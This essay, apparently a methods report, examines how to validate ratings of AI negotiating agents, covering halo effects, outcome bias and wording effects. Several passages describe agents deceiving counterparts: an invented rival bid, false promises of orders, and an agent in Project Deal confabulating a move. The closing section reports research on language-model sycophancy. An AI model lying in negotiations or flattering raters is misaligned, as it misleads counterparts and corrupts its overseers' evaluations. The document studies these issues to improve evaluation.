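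Ratings collected later can account for some lies. If an agent gets a lower price by promising orders the manufacturer will never place, the supplier will find out when the orders don't arrive, so a rating collected six months later can reflect the lie. But if the agent invents a rival bid, nothing that happens after the contract is signed will necessarily expose it.

In Project Deal, an agent arranging a free day with a colleague's dog for the employee it represented explained a delay by writing that "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The agent may not have been trying to gain anything, and the dog outing went ahead. But the agent on the other side couldn't have known that the move was fictional, while the employee would have seen it at once.

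The purchasing manager, as the agent's principal, knows whether there was a rival bid, because it would be in his files. But he also benefits from the lower price and may have encouraged the bluff, so the group would do better to ask him for the files than for his opinion of the agent's honesty.

Suppliers can misjudge concessions too. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that many negotiators didn't realise when their interests were completely compatible with the other side's, and settled for worse agreements as a result. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier both prefer delivery on the first of the month, but the supplier assumes that the manufacturer wants it later. Agent 4 presents agreeing to the first as a concession and gets a lower price in return. The supplier may think the agent was generous, although the agent gave up nothing.

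### Is the counterpart rating the agent or the deal?

Even when a supplier sees everything she needs, her rating may partly reflect how much she was paid. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides older evidence from small neural networks trained on human dialogues. Each agent bargained by text with people over books, hats and balls, which were worth different numbers of points to each side. Someone who walked away without a deal got nothing.

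The researchers trained some agents to be selfish and some to be fair, using a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. If the agent earns $x_i$ points and its partner earns $x_j$, the reward is

$$U_i = x_i - a\max(0, x_j - x_i) - b\max(0, x_i - x_j)$$

The selfish agents had *a* and *b* set to zero, so only their own points counted. The fair agents had both set to .75, so they lost three-quarters of a point for every point of difference, whether they were ahead or behind. A split of 8 points to 2 in its favour is worth 8 to a selfish agent but 3.5 to a fair one, for which 6 points each would be worth more. The researchers trained each type against three partners (a model that imitated people, a selfish agent and a fair agent), which made six agents in all.

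In 583 conversations, people liked the fair agents more and were more satisfied with the results. They also earned more points with them, an average of 5.73 compared with 5.16. Chawla and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to the extra points. A validation study with the same pattern would show that people prefer fair agents, but not whether they valued the fairness or the points.

Payment does not fully explain how much people liked the agents. The selfish agent that had trained against another selfish agent left its human partners with 6.18 points on average, more than any of the fair agents did (5.59 to 5.87). If liking depended only on payment, this agent should have had the highest ratings. Its ratings were the highest among the selfish agents but only came close to those of the fair ones.

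People may have rated this agent lower because bargaining with it took more effort. Its conversations averaged 6.3 messages, compared with fewer than 5 for each of the fair agents. In one, it refused an offer of all the hats and one ball, then demanded the hats and at least one ball. The bargaining was tiresome, but the deal was good for both sides, with 7 points for the person and 9 for the agent. To test whether the effort lowered the ratings, the researchers would need to compare ratings from people who earned the same number of points with different agents.

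The problem persists with language models. In the competition Vaccaro and colleagues ran, the warm agents that left a better impression also took less for themselves. But an agent that gives up part of a gain it could have kept has cooperated, and the supplier is right to give it credit, so some of the influence her payment has on her rating is legitimate. She can't, however, distinguish this from a concession like Haiku's, where the agent bargains badly.

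### What an observer adds

Having no stake in the price seems to help observers judge a negotiation. *They saw a negotiation* (1995) compared negotiators with people who watched. Neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to detect that the two sides' interests were compatible. In a second experiment, high involvement made partisan observers less accurate and neutral ones more accurate, and a third experiment replicated this. The group should therefore recruit observers from outside the manufacturer's purchasing department and give them a reason to care about getting the answers right. However, the experiments did not test whether observers could spot a lie.

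The emotional tone of a negotiation can distract even neutral observers from the issues. Thompson and Kim (2000), in *How the Quality of Third Parties' Settlement Solutions Are Affected by the Relationship Between Negotiators*, showed people videotaped negotiations and asked them to recommend a settlement. The negotiators got on well in half of the tapes and badly in the other half. Observers recommended the most efficient settlements when they saw a good relationship and believed it was genuine. They did significantly worse when they saw a bad relationship and believed it was genuine.

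The observer's main advantage is that the group can decide what evidence to provide. An observer who has only the transcript will miss agent 12's invented bid for the same reason the supplier did. An observer who also has the manufacturer's files can check whether any rival supplier made that bid. An observer who has the instructions can see that agent 15 was never meant to reach an agreement and that agent 7 stopped at a real limit.

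Researchers who control both sides of a simulation can measure more. In *E-Commerce Bench*, they know the lowest price each supplier could accept, so they can calculate how much of the bargaining range a model keeps. Accepting the first quote scores .50, and the models ranged from .596 for Kimi K2.6 to .811 for Claude Opus 4.7. This separates the models much better than the agreement rate does, but a high score shows only that a model bargained hard, not that it bargained honestly. The group can't normally get the same figure for its packaging contracts unless the suppliers disclose their costs.

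It would be sensible to give observers the evidence in stages. They could first fill in the form from the transcript alone, then again after seeing the instructions, price limits and relevant files. Agents whose scores drop sharply at the second stage looked better in the transcript than they were. Observers should not learn the result until they have finished, since knowing how a negotiation ended can change how people judge it.

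Even with the files, an observer who sees that agent 6 sent eleven messages in an hour may not know whether this is normal in the packaging trade or whether the supplier felt harassed. On the treatment view, how the supplier felt is part of what the group wants to measure, and an observer's guess can't replace asking her. Some manufacturers will also refuse to show observers the instructions and files, because these contain commercial secrets.

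The form should therefore go to more than one person. The supplier can answer the items on replies, requests for information, reopened terms, the written contract and her own satisfaction. Only an observer with access to the manufacturer's side can judge the items on false statements and the intention to reach agreement. The manager can give the observer that access and answer a few separate questions about whether the agent did what he asked.

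| Rater | Evidence seen | Interest | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Instructions, limits and the result, but often not the conversation | Good terms for his firm, and sometimes a good name with suppliers | Judging whether the deal met his needs, and providing records that can expose a lie |
| Counterpart | The conversation and whatever happens afterwards on her side, but not the agent's limits or instructions | Good terms for her firm, and perhaps further orders | Reporting how the agent treated her, and any delays, broken promises or lies she discovered |
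| Observer | Whatever the group provides, but none of the experience of being there | No stake in the result, but possibly little reason to read carefully | Judging truthfulness and good faith from the transcript, instructions and records together |

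## Does one overall impression drive all the ratings?

The supplier answers most of the form, but she may not judge each item separately. If agent 3 was pleasant to deal with, she may also recall that it replied promptly and explained its refusals, whether or not it did. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*: one overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. If the effect is strong, the group learns little more from nine items than from one.

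### Officers and a lecturer

Thorndike (1920) named the effect after studying how US Army officers rated their subordinates. The army told officers to rate physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character separately, judging each independently of the others, but they don't seem to have managed this. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook from the 1920s, repeats Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated .51 with his ratings of physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. Intelligent cadets may well make better leaders, but it is hard to see why they should have so much better physiques. Thorndike thought that officers saw each man as "rather good or rather inferior" in general and let this impression influence the separate ratings.

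Nisbett and Wilson pointed out in *The Halo Effect* (1977) that correlations like these can't prove this, because people with one good quality may really tend to have others. So they ran an experiment in which 118 students each watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one interview and cold in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

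On an eight-point scale, students liked the warm version more than the cold one (5.48 compared with 3.18). Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same appearance irritating. His mannerisms got similar reactions. About half of those who saw the warm version found his accent appealing, but nearly everyone who saw the cold version found it irritating.

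He might have smiled more when he was being warm. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. Without sound, the students couldn't tell whether his accent had changed, so the result for the accent is less secure.

Most students denied that their liking for the lecturer had affected the other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. The group therefore can't learn much by asking suppliers whether their general opinion of an agent influenced their answers.

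In a weaker form of the effect, people guess about qualities they know nothing about. A supplier does this if she answers "no" to the item on false statements because the agent seemed honest. The "can't tell" option should help with such guesses. It wouldn't have helped Nisbett and Wilson's students, because they could see the lecturer's face.

### True and illusory halo

When ratings of two qualities correlate because the qualities do go together, psychologists speak of *true halo*. *Illusory halo* is the part that the rater adds. A simple model contains both:

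$$R_{ij} = Q_{ij} + H_i$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the rating of agent *i* on item *j*, $Q_{ij}$ is the agent's actual level of the quality that item *j* is meant to measure, and $H_i$ is the rater's overall impression of the agent, which enters every item equally. Suppose that fairness, promptness and the overall impression are unrelated to one another and each have a variance of 1. The fairness and promptness ratings then share only the impression, so their covariance is 1. Each rating has a variance of 2, so the correlation between them is .50, although fair agents are no more prompt than unfair ones.

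If the real qualities correlate ρ and the impression has variance *h*, the ratings correlate

$$r = \frac{\rho + h}{1 + h}$$

Very different situations can therefore produce the same figure:

| Correlation between the real qualities | Variance of the shared impression | Correlation between the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | .50 |
| .25 | .5 | .50 |
| .50 | 0 | .50 |

Someone who has only the ratings can't tell which row applies. A low correlation doesn't rule out halo, because random error pulls correlations down. If ρ is .50 and each rating includes the overall impression, with variance .5, and random error, with variance 1, the ratings would correlate only .40. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* offers this kind of explanation for studies in which ratings correlated less than the real qualities did.

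The checks that developers run on questionnaires can't show whether one overall impression drives all the ratings. Suppose a scale has fourteen items about unrelated qualities, and the shared impression again has a variance of 1. Every pair of items then correlates .50, a single factor accounts for half the variance, and Cronbach's alpha is .93. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has the same number of items and the same average alpha, and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* reports that one factor explained 47% to 55% of the variance in the card-game samples. I chose the example's numbers for convenience, and the match isn't evidence that the scale measures halo, since its developers meant all the items to reflect one quality, but the published figures would look much the same if it did measure halo.

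Ratings of job performance seem to contain both kinds of halo. One way to separate them is to compare correlations within one rater's answers with correlations between different raters. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies and estimated that halo inflated the correlations between qualities by 33% for supervisors and 63% for peers. After they corrected for halo and three other sources of error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance, so good workers tend to be good at several things. The 60% figure depends heavily on the corrections, though. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* gives 27.4% for the uncorrected correlations between raters.

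### A game that forecasts only likeability

Illusory halo contaminates the criterion much as pleasant writing did in the earlier example, except that it affects every item at once. Suppose the game score correlates .60 with how much suppliers like an agent and zero with how fair, prompt, open or consistent it actually is. Suppose also that these four qualities are unrelated and that the model above holds, with liking as the shared impression. By the same arithmetic as before, the game score will correlate .42 with the suppliers' ratings of each of the four qualities.

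The group might take these for four separate findings, when the game forecasts none of the four qualities.

Averaging the four ratings makes the error worse. The correlation with the game rises to .54 because averaging partly cancels out the real qualities but not the raters' liking for the agent. With more items, the correlation would approach .60 and alpha would rise too, but neither increase would show whether the game predicts fair dealing.

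### Evidence about AI systems

There is little direct evidence of a halo effect in people's ratings of AI agents, and the studies below did not involve bargaining. The most useful one, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), varied a language model's warmth and competence separately. Perceived warmth rose by 2.83 points from the least to the most warm version, and by 0.86 points from the least to the most competent version. The second increase looks like a halo effect, but people may also reasonably take a careless answer as a sign that the system isn't trying to help them. In a 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues, described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more although its guidance was objectively worse.

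Other evidence is correlational and has the problem shown in the table above. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated 776 conversations with seven AI models. Ratings of response quality and task effectiveness correlated at .79 across conversations. When scores were averaged for each model, every pair of qualities correlated above .94. The paper attributes the correlations above .94 to the small number of models and to averaging, which removes the variation between conversations.

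Averaging removes the effect of one rater's passing mood, but not of an impression that most raters share, for instance because a model has an attractive manner with everyone. This matters for the purchasing agents because a validation study compares each agent's average ratings. If the twenty agents' averages for fairness and helpfulness correlated .95, the group could hardly tell which of the two the game predicts.

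The teamwork scales give some reason to think that people don't rate everything on one impression. Perceived cooperativity was more closely tied to competence than to warmth in each of the seven samples where people rated both. A single impression that affected every answer equally would not produce this consistent difference, unless people's warmth ratings were noisier than their competence ratings. People also filled in the scales in one sitting, which the developers say may have inflated the correlations.

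Replacing people with model judges doesn't remove halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve model judges with trained people who scored student essays on several traits. It measured how far the trait scores moved together beyond what a statistical model predicted. When both groups scored the same traits on the same essays, the model judges showed less halo than people. On one set of essays, the median for the model judges was .19, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On another, it was .37, compared with .53 and .59. An initial comparison had shown more halo in the model judges, with an average of .26 compared with .15 for people, but the two groups had not scored the same traits on the same essays.

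Irrelevant information can sway model judges as well. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that language models' codes shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points when a sentence added to the prompt said that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model. A group that uses model judges should at least hide the names of the agents' developers from the judges.

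### Does halo make ratings less accurate?

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists treated halo as a common error to remove. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, reviewed the research and found every major part of this view wrong or problematic. They thought researchers had failed to separate true from illusory halo and that the consequences of halo errors were often unclear. They called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. A year earlier, *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* had argued that measures of halo were only weakly related to each other and unrelated to rating accuracy.

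An overall impression can bias specific ratings, but it also contains information. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of admissions interviews, summarises an argument from Murphy and colleagues that halo can improve specific ratings if the overall impression is a valid predictor of them. For example, a supplier may not remember whether agent 8 answered her fourth proposal within two days, but if she remembers that it was generally reliable, her guess will be better than it would be without that impression.

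We can extend the model to see when this works. Let the supplier's memory of one quality contain random error with a variance of 1, the same as the variance of the quality itself. Without halo, her rating correlates .71 with the real quality. Now add an overall impression, also with a variance of 1, that correlates *a* with the quality. The rating's accuracy becomes

$$\frac{1 + a}{\sqrt{3 + 2a}}$$

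Accuracy falls to .58 if the impression is unrelated to the quality and rises to .84 if the two correlate at .80. At a correlation of about .37, the impression neither raises nor lowers accuracy.

I think Murphy and colleagues are right that halo is not harmful in itself, but their argument is weakest for the items that matter most here. A supplier's overall impression of an agent is probably a good guide to how promptly it replied. It may be no guide to whether the agent invented a rival bid, and if skilled liars are also charming, *a* could be negative. Better accuracy on an item also doesn't fix the validation problem, because scores in a game that rewards likeability can still correlate with the impression instead of the quality being rated.

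### Remedies

Asking about specific acts reduces the influence of a rater's general impression, known as halo, but doesn't eliminate it. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes that used rating scales anchored in examples of behaviour. Independent raters agreed, yet their ratings still showed halo, so agreement doesn't prove that raters judged each act separately. The form asks suppliers to copy in messages, which are a better safeguard against halo.

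Dividing the items among different raters, as the group plans to do, also weakens halo. If one person rates fairness and another rates promptness, and their impressions are unrelated, the correlation of .50 in the first example drops to zero. If half the variance in each impression is shared because everyone finds the agent charming, the correlation is .25. The raters should also differ in what they see. In *Evaluating the Quality of Social Work Supervision in UK Children's Services*, social workers' ratings of different aspects of their supervision correlated strongly. The researchers suggest that the social workers were rating the relationship as a whole, while the research team, who worked from audio recordings, rated specific skills. They also say that their coding scheme was unfinished and may not have measured skill well.

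Observers who read all twenty transcripts can rate every agent on one quality before moving on to the next quality. The 1920s handbook recommended this method. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, on university admissions, cites research in which the method reduced halo compared with scoring each application in full before starting another. A supplier who has dealt with only one agent can't use it.

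Model judges can similarly rate each criterion separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it judges at the same time, even when the response stays the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave its judges one criterion at a time in its main runs, partly to avoid halo.

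Training raters to avoid halo is less promising. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to training about rating errors, training in accurate rating, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped performances. Error training reduced halo but did not make the ratings more accurate. Accuracy training made them more accurate, and people who received it alone were more accurate than those who received both kinds. Raters who are warned about halo may give different scores even to qualities that do go together. The group should instead show observers example transcripts and explain what counts as, say, reopening a settled term.

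Identifying halo-prone raters and dropping them would not help much either. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that a rater's halo on one occasion only weakly predicted their halo on the next. The stability coefficient was .20 when raters judged the same people behaving differently, and .18 when both the people and their behavior changed.

Because the form already has an overall item, the group could statistically remove whatever each specific answer shares with it. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* argues that this inevitably also removes some true variation. An agent that answers proposals and gives reasons really is more likely to be trying to reach agreement, but the correction would treat that link as error.

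The surest way to detect illusory halo is to change one quality and hold the others fixed, as Nisbett and Wilson did. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, people who read about experts such as a doctor and a mechanic rated those who had made a mistake as less moral, even though the text said every expert had examined the problem carefully. They also rated experts who worked for profit as less competent. But *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* found that the attractiveness of a person's photograph did not affect judgements of malpractice.

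This kind of experiment is easier with AI agents than with lecturers, because the group can edit a transcript and leave everything else unchanged. It could make a second version of one of agent 7's negotiations in which the agent reopens an agreed delivery date, keeping the number of messages and the timestamps the same. Half the observers would read each version. The edited version should get lower ratings for consistency, and perhaps for good faith. If observers of the edited version also report that the agent replied more slowly, that difference is illusory halo, and the group can use its size to judge how far to trust the separate items.

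## Does knowing how the deal ended change the rating?

Editing a transcript can also show whether observers rate the negotiation or its ending. Suppose agent 10 bargains honestly with a packaging supplier for three weeks and they settle on $9.95 a unit. The manufacturer's board, over which agent 10 has no influence, then either approves the contract or cancels the product. If observers who read about the cancellation rate agent 10's good faith lower than observers who read about the approval, they are showing *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision or its maker by a result the maker did not control.

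### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The description had two versions, with the same 8% risk but different outcomes. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

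The experimenters asked eight of the students afterwards whether results should count. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successful decisions higher.

Each student rated both versions, and many repeated their first answer from memory, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations.

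Most people in the replication thought the result *should* count, so part of the gap may come from how they understood the question. Only 44 said it definitely or probably shouldn't, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 compared with 0.96). The size of their bias is uncertain because the group is so small.

Even a result that never happened can affect the ratings. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, people rated his thinking 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. A purchasing manager could likewise rate agent 10 lower if it fixes a price for the year and the price of cardboard then falls.

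### Paying people for their luck

People who rate an imaginary surgeon have nothing at stake, so economists have run similar experiments with money. In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), one student, the agent, chose between a sure payment and a lottery on behalf of another student, the principal. In one round, the choice was between $9 and a one-in-four chance of $30. The experimenters rolled a die in front of everyone to settle the lottery. The principal then shared up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and a randomly selected third person.

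When the agent chose the sure payment, the lottery's outcome did not affect what the principal received. Principals still gave the agent less when the lottery would have won. Their ratings of how they felt about the agent's choice followed much the same pattern.

In Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019), principals could see exactly how much effort an agent had made. A principal won $6 if a die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one number, and the agent could buy her up to four more for 50 cents each. She saw how many the agent had bought, and could then pay to reduce the agent's earnings. Each extra number lowered this punishment by 36 cents on average, while a lucky roll lowered it by 67 cents, almost as much as two extra numbers.

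Disappointment at losing doesn't fully explain this, because people with no money at stake in the die roll did the same. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online to set punishments for agents. These participants punished 20 cents less for each number the agent had bought and 28 cents less after a win. So although the group has good reasons to use observers with no stake in the contracts, this won't protect their ratings from outcome bias.

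The participants in these experiments were all judging other people. Hidalgo and colleagues argue in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by their results. If that applies to purchasing agents, knowing the result could distort ratings of them even more than it did in these experiments. But the book predates today's language-model agents, which can explain what they are trying to do, so people may be more willing to credit them with intentions. The group would do better to measure the bias with its own transcripts than to use an estimate from other studies.

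### When the result is fair evidence

The result is sometimes relevant, though. Baron and Hershey distinguish between what only the decision-maker knew and what the judge knows as well. A judge who knows everything the decision-maker knew learns nothing more about the decision from the result, but one who knows less can use it as a clue to the missing information, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide that information. The supplier knows less than the agent because she can't see its instructions or the manufacturer's files.

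For example, suppose that 20% of agents promise future orders that they know the manufacturer won't place. When the promise is false, the orders fail to arrive 90% of the time. When it is honest, they fail to arrive 10% of the time, because demand has dropped. If the supplier's orders don't arrive, the probability that the agent lied to her is

$$\frac{.20 \times .90}{.20 \times .90 + .80 \times .10} \approx .69$$

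She is right to lower her rating, because the missing orders have raised the probability of a lie from 20% to 69%. But an observer who knows from the manufacturer's plans that it intended to place the orders should ignore that they never arrived.

Results can also reveal a lack of effort. *Why Blame?*, the University of Melbourne's summary of the experiment by Gurdal and colleagues, gives the example of an agent who turns down a risky venture that would have returned $30. The venture may have been more promising than it looked, and the agent may not have examined it carefully. Gurdal and colleagues suggest that their principals were following a habit that makes sense when effort is hidden.

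They also point out that paying an agent by results can be rational even when the principal is sure the agent worked hard, because the prospect of that payment made the agent work. This is a good argument about contracts, but in a validation study it doesn't justify rating an agent by its luck. The group wants to measure what the agents did, and ratings that also reward luck are a less accurate measure of that.

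### A correlation that runs through the result

Outcome bias can make a game look valid when it measures nothing about conduct. Suppose that the manufacturer happened to give its high-scoring agents the easier contracts, so the game score correlates .30 with how well the deals turned out. Suppliers judge the agents largely by their deals, so the ratings correlate .60 with the result. If nothing else links the score to the ratings, the two will correlate

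$$.30 \times .60 = .18$$

The group might report this result as a weak but encouraging sign that the game predicts good conduct, although the result provides no evidence about conduct.

One way to check is to calculate a *partial correlation*, which estimates how strongly two measures would be related among agents with the same result. With *x* for the game score, *y* for the rating and *z* for the result, it is

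$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here the numerator is .18 − .18, so the partial correlation is zero. The apparent validity has disappeared, as it should.

The trouble is that it would also disappear if the game were a good one. Suppose instead that the game score correlates .50 with the agents' real conduct, and that good conduct leads to good deals, with a correlation of .60. The score then correlates .50 × .60 = .30 with the result. The suppliers see little of the conduct, so they infer it from how the deal went, and their ratings again correlate .60 with the result. All the figures that the group can observe are the same as before:

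| Correlation | High scorers got easier contracts | Good conduct led to good deals |
|---|---|---|
| Game score and result | .30 | .30 |
| Result and rating | .60 | .60 |
| Game score and rating | .18 | .18 |
| Game score and rating, controlling for result | 0 | 0 |
| Game score and real conduct (unobserved) | 0 | .50 |

Controlling for the result overcorrects in the right-hand column because it removes the information about conduct that the result contains. Even if suppliers could see conduct perfectly, controlling for the result would lower the correlation between their ratings and the game score from .50 to .42.

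It is safer to control for events that the agents couldn't influence, such as a change in the price of cardboard or a cancelled product. The group could also assign contracts to agents at random, so that high scorers don't systematically get the easier ones. With only twenty agents, however, any such correction will be imprecise. By the standard approximation, a partial correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.45 to .45.

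### When the rater knows the test score

The manager who sees the game scores before he rates the agents creates a different problem. Suppose the game score is unrelated to conduct, and both have a variance of 1. The manager judges conduct accurately but adds half a point to his rating for every point of game score. His ratings will then correlate .45 with the score:

$$\frac{.5}{\sqrt{1 + .5^2}} \approx .45$$

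The game score itself contaminates the ratings, so the group can't fix this by controlling for it. Doing so would also remove any real relationship between the game and conduct.

A reputation can have the same effect if it reflects the test score, and it may also reflect luck in earlier deals. Brownback and Kuhn showed another 100 people a single round and paid them for correctly guessing how many numbers the agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. People could see how many the agent bought in that round, but still guessed 0.16 higher if the principal had won. If suppliers think the same way, an agent that is lucky with its first supplier may start its next negotiation with a better reputation than its conduct deserves.

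The simplest safeguard is to keep the scores sealed until all the ratings have been collected. The group could also run the game after the contract talks, so that nobody could know the scores during the talks. The study would then no longer strictly test a forecast, but this matters less if each agent's model and instructions stay the same throughout. Sealing the scores won't help much if suppliers know which model an agent uses and have read about its performance on similar tests.

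### Keeping observers from the ending

Asking observers to ignore the result probably won't be enough, since Baron and Hershey's students showed the bias even though they believed results shouldn't count. The group also can't rely on observers to avoid learning the result. In one version of Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, principals could choose whether to see the die before setting the punishment. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% paid 25 cents to look.

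The group should not tell raters how the deal ended. When Brownback and Kuhn hid the die roll until the principals had decided on a punishment, each extra number the agent had bought lowered the punishment by 57 cents, compared with 36 cents when the principals saw the roll first. This suggests that people pay more attention to conduct when they don't know the result, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = .08).

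The group could cut each transcript just before the last offer is accepted or refused. But this would leave out later conduct, such as an agent reopening the delivery date on the morning of signing or sending a contract that doesn't match what it agreed to. Observers should therefore record their ratings of the cut transcript first, then read the rest and rate the later conduct separately. They must leave the first ratings unchanged so that the ending doesn't influence them.

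Someone other than the manufacturer should decide what observers see. When Brownback and Kuhn let agents choose whether to show principals the die, the agents revealed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses. A manufacturer that wants its agents to look good could similarly send observers its most successful contracts.

Showing different observers the same transcript with different endings measures the bias but doesn't prevent it. The endings must be events that the agent could not have caused, like the board's decision about agent 10. If one version ends with the supplier refusing to sign, observers may reasonably suspect that the agent did something wrong that the transcript doesn't show, so a lower rating would not prove bias.

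This experiment should also include a version with no ending. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues had one, so their results can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 0.77 standard deviations when the patient made the decision himself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, the group would need about 27 observers for each version. A cancelled packaging order is less shocking than a death, so the gap may be smaller here, and detecting a gap of 0.3 would take about 175 observers for each version.

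This test is easier to run with model judges, because the same model can rate each version in a separate session and, unlike the students, won't remember its earlier answers. The group would still need to test people separately, because a model judge's bias is weak evidence of an observer's.

Side-by-side comparison is harder to recommend. An observer comparing agent 10 with agent 11 can see differences in how they bargained, but if one deal succeeded and the other collapsed, that may be the most obvious difference. According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and colleagues found in 2016 that drawing attention to people's intentions before asking for an evaluation reduced outcome bias, especially when several decision-makers were involved. If the group uses comparisons, it should remove the endings and have observers write down what each agent was trying to achieve before choosing between them.

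### Why suppliers can rarely be kept blind

None of this works well for suppliers. The sales manager took part in the talks, so she knows whether they ended in a contract and at what price. Principals usually know the result too, as they did in Project Deal. The group could ask the sales manager for a rating halfway through the talks, but by then she already has a fair idea of how they are going. Stopping a real negotiation for a questionnaire may also change how both sides behave.

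The group can still hide later events from the suppliers. If every contract needs the board's approval, suppliers can rate the agents before hearing the decision, so later luck can't affect that rating. The group should keep this early rating alongside the six-month rating, which can reflect broken promises, and check the manufacturer's records before treating a drop between the two as evidence of bad faith.

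Asking suppliers whether they would deal with the agent again may also help. The Harvard Gazette's *What really matters* (2009) describes a study led by Fiery Cushman in which people punished or rewarded accidents based more on results than on intentions. But Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, found that people choose partners differently. In the experiment, one student rolled a die to divide $4 with another. A "fair" die had a two-thirds chance of splitting the money equally, and a "selfish" die had the same chance of giving it all to the student who rolled.

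Thirty-one of the students on the receiving end could add to or subtract from the roller's earnings. Fourteen of them took account of which die the roller had chosen, and 14 took account of how it landed. Other students could only decide whether to play another round with the same person, and they based that decision almost entirely on the choice of die.

Baron and Hershey's evidence suggests the opposite. They asked students on a decision-making course to imagine that another student was choosing between decks of cards for both of them. When the other student chose an unfamiliar deck first and won twice, 13 students became more willing to let that person choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

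The results may differ because people needed to know different things about their partner. The choice of die showed whether a partner meant to be fair, but the card players had to judge whether someone chose well, and many seem to have mistaken luck for skill. A supplier deciding whether to deal with agent 10 again will probably care about both its intentions and its skill. The group could ask her to explain her answer, so that it can separate suppliers who would return because the agent was honest from those who would return because the last contract made money.

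## Do politeness and fluency earn ratings that conduct does not?

A supplier may be willing to deal with agent 10 again because it was honest, because its contract was profitable, or just because she liked its manners. Language models can easily write pleasantly, so the group needs to know how much of an agent's rating can come from wording alone.

Suppose agent 5 rejects the supplier's price of $10.20 a unit and repeats its own offer of $9.80. It could do this in several ways:

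| Wording | Message |
|---|---|
| Plain | "No. Our offer is still $9.80." |
| Courteous | "Thank you for the quote. I'm afraid our offer is still $9.80." |
| Fluent and confident | "The right price for this contract is clearly $9.80, and our offer stands." |
| Agreeing with the supplier | "You're right that your boxes are the best on the market. Our offer is still $9.80." |

All four messages leave the supplier with the same offer. If she rates agent 5 as fairer after reading one message than another, the wording has affected her rating. The comparison doesn't perfectly separate wording from substance, since she may also infer from the confident message that further haggling is pointless.

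### Courtesy, confidence and agreement

The evidence from bargaining is mixed on whether courtesy improves a negotiator's ratings. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (2019), Jeong, Minson and colleagues compared negotiators who made the same first offers in either warm and friendly or tough and firm language. The warm negotiators got worse prices, and in the laboratory their counterparts were no more satisfied. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) contrast this with a study by Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson, in which strategic displays of positive emotion helped negotiators close deals and gain concessions. They suspect that the results only seem to conflict, because each study compared a few broad styles and so captured a small part of a more complicated pattern.

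The evidence on confident wording is clearer, although it comes from people checking text instead of bargaining. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive answers and asked people to mark the errors. People noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive answers than those answers contained. An observer could likewise fail to check agent 12's invented rival bid because the agent stated it so firmly.

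Agreement with the rater also earns approval. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants. In data that developers had used for training, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. They sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

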